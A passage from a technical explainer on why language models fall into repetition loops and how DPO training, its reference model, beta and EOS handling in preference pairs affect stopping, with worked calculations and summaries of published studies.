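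Even a perfect model would show some gap here, because the most probable word is often a common one that has already appeared. Welleck and colleagues also found that a different loss, unlikelihood training, reduced repetition. But that loss penalizes repeated tokens directly, so it would probably help whatever the original cause.

A model fine-tuned on example answers has to continue its own text in use, where small errors can build up. This mismatch does not seem to be the whole problem, because repetition also occurs when a model trains on its own outputs. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of such training, on-policy distillation, for mathematics problems. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that could see the reference solution. The gap between the two models' EOS probabilities grew during training, and outputs that hit the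 length limit often consisted largely of repetition.

The student also sometimes stopped too early. In 93 cases, its wrong solution was shorter than the teacher's correct one. When He and colleagues removed the EOS token from these solutions and let the teacher continue them, the teacher reached the right answer in 34. Training a model on its own text is therefore not enough if the training signal does not clearly distinguish good places to stop from bad ones.

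**Repetition in the data.** Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the text in each of five datasets by how often pairs of adjacent words recurred, split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention during training substantially reduced repetition in its output. They argue that remedies aimed at other supposed causes work because they, too, penalize repetition in the data.

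A toy experiment by Pipis and colleagues shows how little looping data may be needed to make a model loop. They trained small models to find a path through a branching graph, using examples that sometimes returned to the start. When one example in a thousand did nothing but loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose with each loop and approached 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. The two columns in the table of copies above differ in the same way.

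Training data cannot fully explain looping, because Pipis and colleagues' small reasoning model looped far more often than the larger model whose outputs it learned from. They attribute the difference to errors in learning. Suppose the correct next step has a probability of 0.7 in the training data and going back has 0.3. If the small model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding always chooses it.

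In one case, the larger model took over the small model's output just before a loop and made progress on the problem instead of looping. This account fits loops inside an unfinished answer, where the next step is difficult. It fits the Canberra example less well, because the correct next step there is always the same token, EOS.

### What evidence would separate them

These explanations can all be partly right. Cardoso and colleagues, for instance, describe repetition as the result of several interacting factors. Comparing remedies does little to settle the question, since a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. A better experiment would change one factor and leave the others alone:

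| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The decoding rule, with the same model | Loops disappear under full sampling, and answers also end on time |
| Training objective | The loss, without any special penalty for repeated tokens | Repetition falls although the data is the same |
| Mismatch between training and use | Whether the model continues example text or its own, with equally good targets | Repetition falls only with its own text |
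| Repetition in the data | The amount of repetition, with topic and length held constant | Repetition in the output rises and falls with it |

Even a clear result might apply to only one kind of model. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that researchers who test causes have to train their own models, which limits them to a few models and one training recipe. It calls for making the same measurement on many independently trained models. It also cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form. If so, the data explanation and the copying explanation describe two stages of the same process.

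### Fine-tuning can lower or raise looping

The effect of SFT depends on what the example answers contain. Li, Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on three datasets and measured the share of word pairs in its outputs that were repeats:

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
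| Alpaca and Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Alpaca removed most of the repetition, while the Wikipedia data increased it. The increase depends on the measure, since repeated four-word sequences fell slightly, from 38.5% to 36.8%. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so repetition in the data may not account for the whole gap.

Pipis and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics, the ordinary chat versions of Qwen and Phi-4 models looped very little under greedy decoding, but the versions trained to reason at length looped often. Reasoning examples frequently restate a fact or return to an earlier step, which gives the model more chances to learn cycles. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that loops in such models can repeat the meaning of an argument in ways that tools for removing repeated n-grams miss.

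Pipis and colleagues' small reasoning model also looped more often on harder problems, on 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on easy prompts could therefore miss most of its loops.

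## How DPO moves probability from repeating to stopping

In the stop-or-repeat model, the only parameter for DPO to raise is the stopping probability s. How much a preference pair raises s depends on the DPO loss.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers collected people's comparisons of responses, trained a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well. The paper showed how to pursue the same objective with a single loss computed directly on the compared pairs. Its derivation also explains why the loss contains a reference model and beta.

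### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, a number that is higher for better responses. A model trained only to maximize reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

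β multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the responses the policy p produces. The divergence is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, put both terms under one average:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Added up over all possible responses, the denominators come to some total Z(x), which is usually not one. Dividing by Z(x) turns them into a probability distribution:

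$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between p and p\*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, only when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, the reference model with every probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a single copy of the answer with probability 0.2 and repeats it with probability 0.8. A single copy has a reward of 1, repetition has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which sum to Z = 2.28. The best policy therefore gives a single copy 65% of the time and repeats the answer 35% of the time.

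With a real model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, β times the log-ratio is 0.59 for the single copy and −0.41 for repetition. Both values are below the true rewards by β log Z, which is 0.41, so they still differ by exactly 1.

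Only that difference matters in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. It gives the probability that someone prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy being trained, p_θ, in place of p\* gives the margin m and the DPO loss:

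$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

For each pair, DPO needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under both the model being trained and the reference model. It needs no reward model and generates no text during training.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are noisy, so the worse response sometimes wins. This assumption fits loops poorly when a program labels every loop as rejected. The reward difference that best explains such labels is infinite, so the loss on each pair keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists an alternative loss, IPO, whose developers argue that the standard loss can overfit.

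### The gradient and its weight

A training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen and has no gradient, so it affects the step only through the weight β σ(−m).

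Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin m is zero and every pair has weight σ(−m) = 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation. The weight shrinks as the margin grows. It is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, where the pair has almost no influence on training. If training on other pairs pushes the margin to −2, the weight rises to 0.88 and the pair has more influence than at the start.

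*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin as a sum over tokens and shows that this weight multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair. The first word of an unwanted second copy therefore gets the same weight as a full stop in the tenth copy.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. This baseline, which they called unlikelihood, raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. The two Reddit summaries they published from the resulting model consist almost entirely of the word "when". They left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

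The formula suggests why. A log-probability can fall without limit, so training can always improve the baseline's objective by making the rejected response even less likely. It keeps changing the model long after the rejected response's probability has become negligible, and the damage spreads to other text. Two samples are too few to estimate how often loops occur, but they show that a careless attempt to push down bad text can itself produce loops.

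The result is not evidence against unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues used to reduce repetition. Their loss adds −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. This term's push on the token's logit fades as p approaches zero, while the baseline keeps pushing the logit down however small p becomes.

### What a repetition pair compares

Take the pair for the capital of Australia, with one repetition in the rejected response:

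| Part of the response | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| First boundary | EOS | The |
| Remainder | – | capital of Australia is Canberra. |

The first copy cancels out of the DPO gradient because both responses contain the same tokens after the same text, and DPO subtracts one response's gradient terms from the other's. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of structured records that differ in only a few tokens. It shows that the terms cancel exactly up to the position where the responses first differ or one of them ends.

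DPO therefore does not directly reward or penalize the correct answer in this pair. This is convenient when the answer is already reliable, but if the model gives "Canberra" a probability of only 0.6, the pair does nothing to raise that probability.

At the first boundary, one response has EOS and the other has "The" after the same text. Raising the log-probability of EOS pushes the logit of each token v by 1 − p(v) if v is EOS and by −p(v) otherwise. Lowering the log-probability of "The" does the opposite, with "The" in place of EOS. The p(v) terms cancel, leaving a push of +1 on EOS, −1 on "The" and zero on every other token. These values are the same whatever the current probabilities are, and only the weight scales them.

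After the boundary, nothing cancels the rejected response's terms. The second "Canberra" is the same word as the first, but it follows different text, and Fodeh and colleagues point out that identical tokens need not cancel in that case. DPO lowers the logit of each remaining token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it lowers the logit of a token at 0.99 a hundredth as much as that of one near zero. Xu and colleagues found that each copy makes the next more predictable, so the largest reductions come early in the loop.

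The remainder also doesn't show the model what to generate instead. If "capital" becomes less likely after the second "The", its probability goes to whichever other words were already likely there, and the result could be a reworded repetition. The pair supplies the right continuation, EOS, only at the first boundary.

All of this depends on the two responses starting the same way. Suppose the chosen response is just "Canberra." and the rejected one is the full sentence written twice. They differ from the first token, so DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response's first copy, which is a correct answer. The pair also no longer contrasts EOS with the second copy after the same text. A pair meant to teach stopping should therefore have the same first copy in both responses.

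Rejecting a short loop can still make longer loops less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a mathematical study of how DPO changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair, finds that sharing an opening with the rejected response adds terms that lower a response's probability, and that sharing one with the chosen response does the reverse. An output with three copies begins with the two-copy rejected response, so it loses probability too.

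### The first update

The stop-or-repeat model makes it possible to calculate how far the first step moves s. Let z = log(s/(1 − s)) be the logit of s, and let the rejected response contain k copies, cut off without EOS. Leaving out the shared first copy, and treating each later copy as certain once it has begun, the log-probabilities are

$$\log p(y^+)=\log s,\qquad \log p(y^-)=(k-1)\log(1-s)$$

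Raising z by a small amount changes log s at a rate of 1 − s and log(1 − s) at a rate of −s. The push on z, before the weight, is therefore

$$(1-s)+(k-1)\,s \;=\; 0.8+0.2\,(k-1)\quad\text{at } s=0.2$$

This is 1.0 for two copies and 4.0 for 17 copies. In both cases, EOS in the chosen response contributes 0.8, and each unwanted continuation in the rejected response adds 0.2.

The starting loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or 0.693, in both cases, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start. It would be the same for a model that never looped, so the first loss value in a DPO log does not measure how bad the repetition is.

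With β = 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's software, the starting weight β/2 is 0.05. At a learning rate of 10 on z, chosen only to make the change visible, the two-copy pair raises z by 0.5, which raises s from 0.20 to 0.29. The 17-copy pair raises z by 2.0, which raises s from 0.20 to 0.65.

The fourfold advantage of long loops here depends on s being the same after every copy. If s instead halves with each copy, as in the earlier example, and every boundary has its own logit, the first boundary still gets a push of 1.0. The later ones get 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to less than 0.2 however long the loop is. A real network falls between these cases because it uses the same parameters at every boundary but can also respond differently at each one. Wang and colleagues used rejected responses with 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions, which covers most of the range between the two calculated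 examples.

Long rejected responses can also dominate training. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a paper on converting a language model to work with bytes instead of tokens, the rejected response was longer in 99% of the pairs. The median length was 634 bytes for chosen responses and 4,918 bytes for rejected ones. The paper calls length normalization necessary for this reason.

Length normalization usually means dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Counting the full stop, the Canberra sentence has about seven tokens, so the chosen response has eight with EOS. The push on z becomes

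$$\frac{0.8}{8}+\frac{0.2\,(k-1)}{7k}$$

which is 0.114 for two copies and 0.127 for 17. The fourfold difference shrinks to 11%. However, the first copy no longer cancels, because each of its tokens now counts for 1/8 in the chosen response and only 1/14 or 1/119 in the rejected one. Training then also raises the probability of the answer itself, which is usually welcome.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) proposes a simpler change: cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one. In the Canberra pair, both responses then consist of the shared sentence and one more token, which is EOS in one and "The" in the other. The push on z is exactly 1.0 for any number of copies, and all of it acts at the first boundary.

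Cutting the responses is safe only if the label still holds for what remains. The paper proves that training on equal-length pieces preserves the best policy in theory, but it notes that existing datasets label only whole responses. Its experiment tested how early a difference in quality appears. A model completed responses cut at various points, several times each, and a reward model scored the results. The gap emerged very early and then grew more slowly. For the Canberra question, any second sentence is unnecessary, so rejecting "The" is reasonable. But in a history essay, a sentence beginning with "The" may be what should come next, so the pair would need to show more of the repetition.

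### Whether the rejected response should end in EOS

A loop that ran into the length limit contains no EOS, but training software may add one. Doing so changes what the pair penalizes. Without EOS, the probability of the rejected text is the probability that an output begins with k copies, however it continues:

$$P(N\ge k)=(1-s)^{k-1}$$

With EOS, the output's probability is that of exactly k copies, which has an extra factor of s, the probability of stopping after each copy. Raising s always makes outputs with k or more copies rarer, for any k above 1. But it can make outputs with exactly two copies more common, because a model that rarely stops also rarely stops after the second copy. The probability of exactly two copies is 0.16 at s = 0.2 and 0.25 at s = 0.5.

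The EOS in the rejected response subtracts 1 − s, or 0.8, from the push on z. This cancels the 0.8 from the EOS in the chosen response and leaves only 0.2(k − 1):

| Copies in the rejected response | Push without EOS | s after one step | Push with EOS | s after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 17 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 0.55 |

Ending the rejected response with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token weakens its effect, because the preference pair then both rewards and penalizes stopping. A rejected response with two copies of the repeated text loses four-fifths of its effect this way, while one with 17 copies loses only a fifth.

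The two-copy case also illustrates a wider problem with losses based on a margin. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived how one step changes each response. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and C for the learning rate times the weight:

$$\Delta\log p(y^+)\approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),\qquad \Delta\log p(y^-)\approx C\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

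When the rejected response has two copies and ends in EOS, g⁺ is 0.8 and g⁻ is 0.6. The chosen response changes by 0.16C and the rejected one by 0.12C, so both become more probable, and the margin grows because the chosen one gains more. If the rejected response has no EOS, g⁻ is −0.2 and the changes are +0.80C and −0.20C, so the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended.

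When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, the two log-probabilities rose together in some models and fell together in others. A growing margin therefore does not prove that loops have become rarer, and a developer should check each log-probability separately. Hugging Face's software logs both.

If the network can distinguish the second boundary from the first, the rejected EOS instead trains the model not to stop after the second copy. In the halving example, the stopping probability at that point is 0.1, and the push against it is 0.9. The first boundary still gets its full push of 1.0 towards stopping, so fewer outputs would start to repeat, but those that did would be harder to end.

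Some training libraries add the end-of-sequence (EOS) token automatically. The DPO code in EasyDeL, an open-source library, appends it to every completion, chosen or rejected. Hugging Face's trainer applies the model's chat template to conversational data, which normally has the same effect. By default, the trainer truncates as in SFT, cutting off the end of a long loop and any EOS token there. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the EOS token may therefore remain on short loops but not long ones, and it does the most damage in pairs with short loops.

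One reason to keep EOS in both the chosen and rejected responses is to avoid teaching the model to stop too early. If every chosen response ends in EOS and no rejected response does, the model may learn to favor EOS almost anywhere. An EOS in the rejected response offsets some of this general increase in EOS probability. The risk of early stopping is greatest when all the chosen responses are short, and testing on questions that need long answers would reveal it.

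For loops, leaving EOS out of the rejected response is still the better default. It matches what the model produced and penalizes every output that gets that far into the repetition. The case for this rests on these calculations. To test it directly, one could train two models on the same loops, one with the final EOS and one without, and compare how often each repeats and how often it stops early. The chosen response must keep its EOS in either case.

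It is less clear whether to include the EOS token when an overlong rejected answer ended by itself. The model generated that token, and DPO is derived for complete responses, but including it also lowers the probability of stopping after the unnecessary text. Cutting the rejected answer a sentence or two past the point where the chosen one ends would remove the EOS term and keep the useful contrast between stopping and continuing.

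### What SFT does at the same boundary

SFT on the chosen response also raises EOS after the first copy, and it lowers the alternatives in the process, because the probabilities must sum to one. The difference is in how it divides the push among them. Suppose the model has three options after the answer:

| Next token | Probability | SFT push on its logit | DPO push, before the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
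| EOS | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1 |
| "The", starting another copy | 0.7 | −0.7 | −1 |
| "Many", starting an aside about Sydney | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

At this point, DPO and SFT do nearly the same thing. The SFT loss has no term that specifically penalizes "The", but "The" is the most probable wrong token, so it still gets most of the downward push.

The SFT and DPO updates differ more as training succeeds. Once EOS has a probability of 0.9 and the other two tokens have 0.05 each, SFT pushes EOS up by 0.1 and "The" down by 0.05. DPO still pushes them by +1 and −1, scaled only by a weight that depends on the margin. It can therefore keep making a particular mistake rarer after SFT has nearly stopped changing anything.

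DPO is also more selective, which has a drawback. The loop pair does not directly change the logit of "Many". If a step raises the EOS logit by 0.5 and lowers that of "The" by 0.5, the probability of "Many" rises from 10% to about 12%, because it gains some of the probability that "The" loses. Further steps reduce it again as EOS becomes dominant, but a developer who also wants to remove asides needs pairs that reject them.

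Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone, on Reddit summarization. The fine-tuning did not significantly improve on the SFT model. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above the human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons. The comparison measured overall quality, not repetition. The chosen summaries also came from a similarly trained model, so the SFT model had little new to learn from imitating them.

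SFT and DPO can complement each other, since SFT strengthens the correct answer that cancels out of a DPO pair. *One Byte, One Token* used both. Going straight to DPO hurt precise reasoning. Fine-tuning first on the model's own shortest correct, clean outputs brought accuracy on 300 school-level mathematics problems back to 92.7%.

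## What the reference model and beta do

The DPO loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and multiplies the result by β. The reference model is the baseline for measuring improvement on a preference pair, and β sets how much improvement it takes before the pair loses its influence on training. For a looping model, both affect how far the stopping probability s rises.

### Why the SFT model is the usual reference

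The responses in a preference pair normally come from the SFT model, so Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference whenever they have it. For their dialogue experiment they had the pairs but not the SFT model, so they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that as the reference. Staying close to the reference keeps the policy away from text on which the reward is unreliable and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

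The SFT model also has the skill the developer wants to keep. If a model transcribes documents well but loops on one page in twenty, DPO should remove the loops and leave the transcription alone. A frozen copy of the model serves as a fixed record of how it behaved before DPO.

The reference model constrains the policy less than DPO's derivation suggests. The KL penalty in the derivation averages over everything the policy might write, but the DPO loss computes log-ratios only for the two responses in each pair. Damage to answers on other prompts doesn't raise the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on dialogue comparisons and tested them on unrelated commonsense and mathematics questions. Scores fell significantly after training with DPO or the alternative loss IPO, but held up under a method that adds a separate penalty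 for moving away from the reference.

### A pair can count as correct while the model still loops

The reference also has a drawback, because DPO rewards change relative to a model that already loops. In the Canberra pair, the chosen response is one copy of the sentence and the rejected response is two copies, cut off without EOS. If training raises s from 0.2 to 0.3, the chosen log-ratio is log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and the rejected one is log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model still repeats the answer 70% of the time.

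Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of pairs with a positive margin as "rewards/accuracies". In this example, that share would jump to 100% as soon as s rose above 0.2.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish this reward accuracy from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. One DPO model, Zephyr-7B, ranked 42% of a validation set correctly, although perfect training on the same objective would typically have given about 99%. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

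Ranking accuracy doesn't detect loops reliably either. At s = 0.2, a rejected response with 17 copies has a probability of 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, compared with 20% for the single copy. The pair is therefore ranked correctly before training begins, even though the model is four times as likely to repeat as to stop. It is better to measure the probability of EOS after the first copy, or to generate answers and count the loops.

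The reference model can also weaken training on a pair too soon, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 below that for the rejected one. Training narrows the gap to 1, so the policy still prefers the rejected response. But with β = 1, the margin m is already 2, and the pair's weight σ(−m) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

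How much this matters depends on β and on the size of the gap. For the two-copy pair, the reference model's gap is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. When s reaches 0.5, the weight is still 0.47 at β = 0.1, so training has barely slowed. At β = 5 it would be 0.001. An early drop in the weight is therefore unlikely to explain why a short loop persists at ordinary settings, though gaps between long, dissimilar responses can be much larger.

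Yuan, Yu and colleagues propose a small change, HyPO, that treats the reference model as neutral whenever that model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. With all other settings identical, this raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. Their main result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on benchmarks of general answer quality, also depends on a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin, which together account for about half the gain on the Llama-3 models. They did not measure repetition, so it is unknown whether HyPO reduces loops.

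### How much change beta asks for

A margin of m corresponds to a predicted preference of σ(m) for the chosen response. If P is that preference, the log-ratio difference it requires is

$$D=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A 95% preference for the chosen response requires a margin of log 19, or 2.94, whatever β is. The margin is β times the log-ratio difference, so that difference must be 29.4 at β = 0.1 and 5.9 at β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change before the loss flattens.

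Chen and colleagues express the same relationship as a ratio of probabilities. If a proportion α of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal policy's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is the reference model's ratio multiplied by (α/(1 − α)) to the power 1/β. With α at 0.95, this factor is 361 at β = 0.5 and about six trillion at β = 0.1.

In the stop-or-repeat model, a rejected response with k copies and no EOS gives

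$$D=\log\frac{s}{0.2}-(k-1)\log\frac{1-s}{0.8}$$

This makes it possible to find the s at which each pair reaches 95%:

| β | Log-ratio difference needed | 17 copies rejected: s | Mean copies written | 2 copies rejected: s | Mean copies written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.86 | 1.16 | above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

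At β = 0.5, the 17-copy pair reaches 95% when s is only 0.42, so greedy decoding would still loop forever. β must be below about 0.35 for s to pass 0.5 before this pair reaches 95%.

The two-copy pair requires far more because it has only one unwanted continuation, so nearly all of the log-ratio difference must come from that one boundary. The 17-copy pair spreads the difference over 16 boundaries. Long loops have a stronger effect on s at the start of training but lose their influence at a lower s. A dataset of only long loops therefore needs either a smaller β than one that includes short loops, or shortened rejected responses.

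As with the first update, the contrast shrinks if the network treats each boundary separately.

### Why accounts of beta's direction conflict

Published descriptions of β contradict one another. Hugging Face says that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on repeated rounds of DPO, warns that the policy may move too far from it when β is large.

Some of the confusion comes from notation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the weight of the KL penalty as 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also define β as the inverse of the penalty weight, but their DPO loss multiplies the log-ratios by β, which makes β the penalty weight itself. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write more useful peer-review comments, describes β as the sharpness of the preference. That is accurate, since a sharp curve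 flattens after a small change, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a larger β has a stronger effect on the model.

There is also a real effect in the opposite direction. The gradient carries the weight β σ(−βD), so a larger β makes it larger at the start:

| Log-ratio difference so far | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
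| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 29.4 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

The pair has more weight at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1 until the log-ratio difference reaches about 5, after which it has less. With plain gradient descent and only a few steps, the larger β could therefore move the model further.

In practice the early advantage mostly disappears. Rafailov and colleagues used the RMSprop optimizer, and Hugging Face's default is AdamW. Both divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by five makes little difference. β still affects when pairs lose their influence, and a smaller β allows more change before they do.

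### When one response always wins

The 95% mark is convenient for comparing settings, but training continues past it because the best-fitting reward difference is infinite when a program labels every looping output as rejected.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the ideal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The reference model constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty. Small datasets make this worse because a response that people prefer 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in the sample.

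They illustrated this with three options and three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO ended up always choosing A, however strong the penalty was meant to be. They suggest that training with a separate reward model may avoid the problem by accident, because such models do not fit the infinite rewards and developers usually regularize them.

Their alternative, IPO, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

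$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(D-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In IPO, τ plays the role of β, and the loss rises again if the log-ratio difference D exceeds its target. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5. For the 17-copy pair, this gives s = 0.39, which would leave greedy decoding stuck in the loop. Lowering τ to 0.05 raises the target to 10 and s to 0.54. For the two-copy pair, a target of 5 already gives s = 0.97. Because IPO actually limits D, a developer who uses it against loops has to set τ more carefully.

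Unlimited drift is less worrying for loops than for disputed matters of taste, because a 17-copy answer should have a probability near zero. In the stop-or-repeat model, the drift only takes s to 1. However, pushing up the probability of EOS without limit risks early stopping, because the effect is more likely to spread to unfinished answers.

The strength of DPO therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice of checkpoint as well as on β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularization. These settings matter more with AdamW because, if the weights of all pairs shrink together, the optimizer partly scales the updates back up, so the model may keep changing even when the loss is nearly flat.

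### Values in use

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, 0.5 for Reddit summaries, and values from 0.05 to 5 when they studied the trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model. Their learning rate was 10⁻⁶. They hardly tuned β for summarization and note that the results may understate what DPO can do. By default, Hugging Face's trainer also uses β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which falls to zero over three passes through the data.

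Lower values sometimes work better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, a general set of about 64,000 preference pairs with scores from GPT-4. They then used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a strong model, and corrected the scores for the judge's liking for long answers:

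| β | Mistral-7B: score | Mistral-7B: reward accuracy | Mistral-7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | output broke down |

The best β values were five to ten times lower than the default, but close to the point where quality collapsed. Ranking accuracy kept rising even as the answers got worse, so choosing β by accuracy would have selected the worst of the five settings for the Mistral model. At that setting, β = 0.005, the model ranked 70% of pairs correctly but scored lower than at 0.1.

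Liu and colleagues also compared token probabilities before and after DPO. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, EOS lost the most probability on average. At smaller β, EOS lost more probability and outputs were generally longer. Their preference pairs compared general answer quality and were not designed to train the model to stop. A smaller β probably amplifies whatever effect the pairs have on length. If the rejected responses are loops, the corresponding risk would be answers that end too early.

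Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the preference pairs. On human comparisons of similar responses, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. They also replaced the rejected responses with the output of a small SFT model, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart. On these pairs, a higher β generally helped, which they attribute to overfitting at low β.

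Loop pairs are very easy to tell apart, so this result favours a higher β, while the calculation above shows that a higher β can leave more looping. The two do not strictly conflict, because Wu, Xie and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, and a model could loop less but score worse on that measure. Still, the result is a good reason to start near 0.1 rather than at the 0.01 that suited general preference data.

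Their own method changes β during training. It raises β for a batch whose average margin M is above the running average M₀ and lowers it for a batch below:

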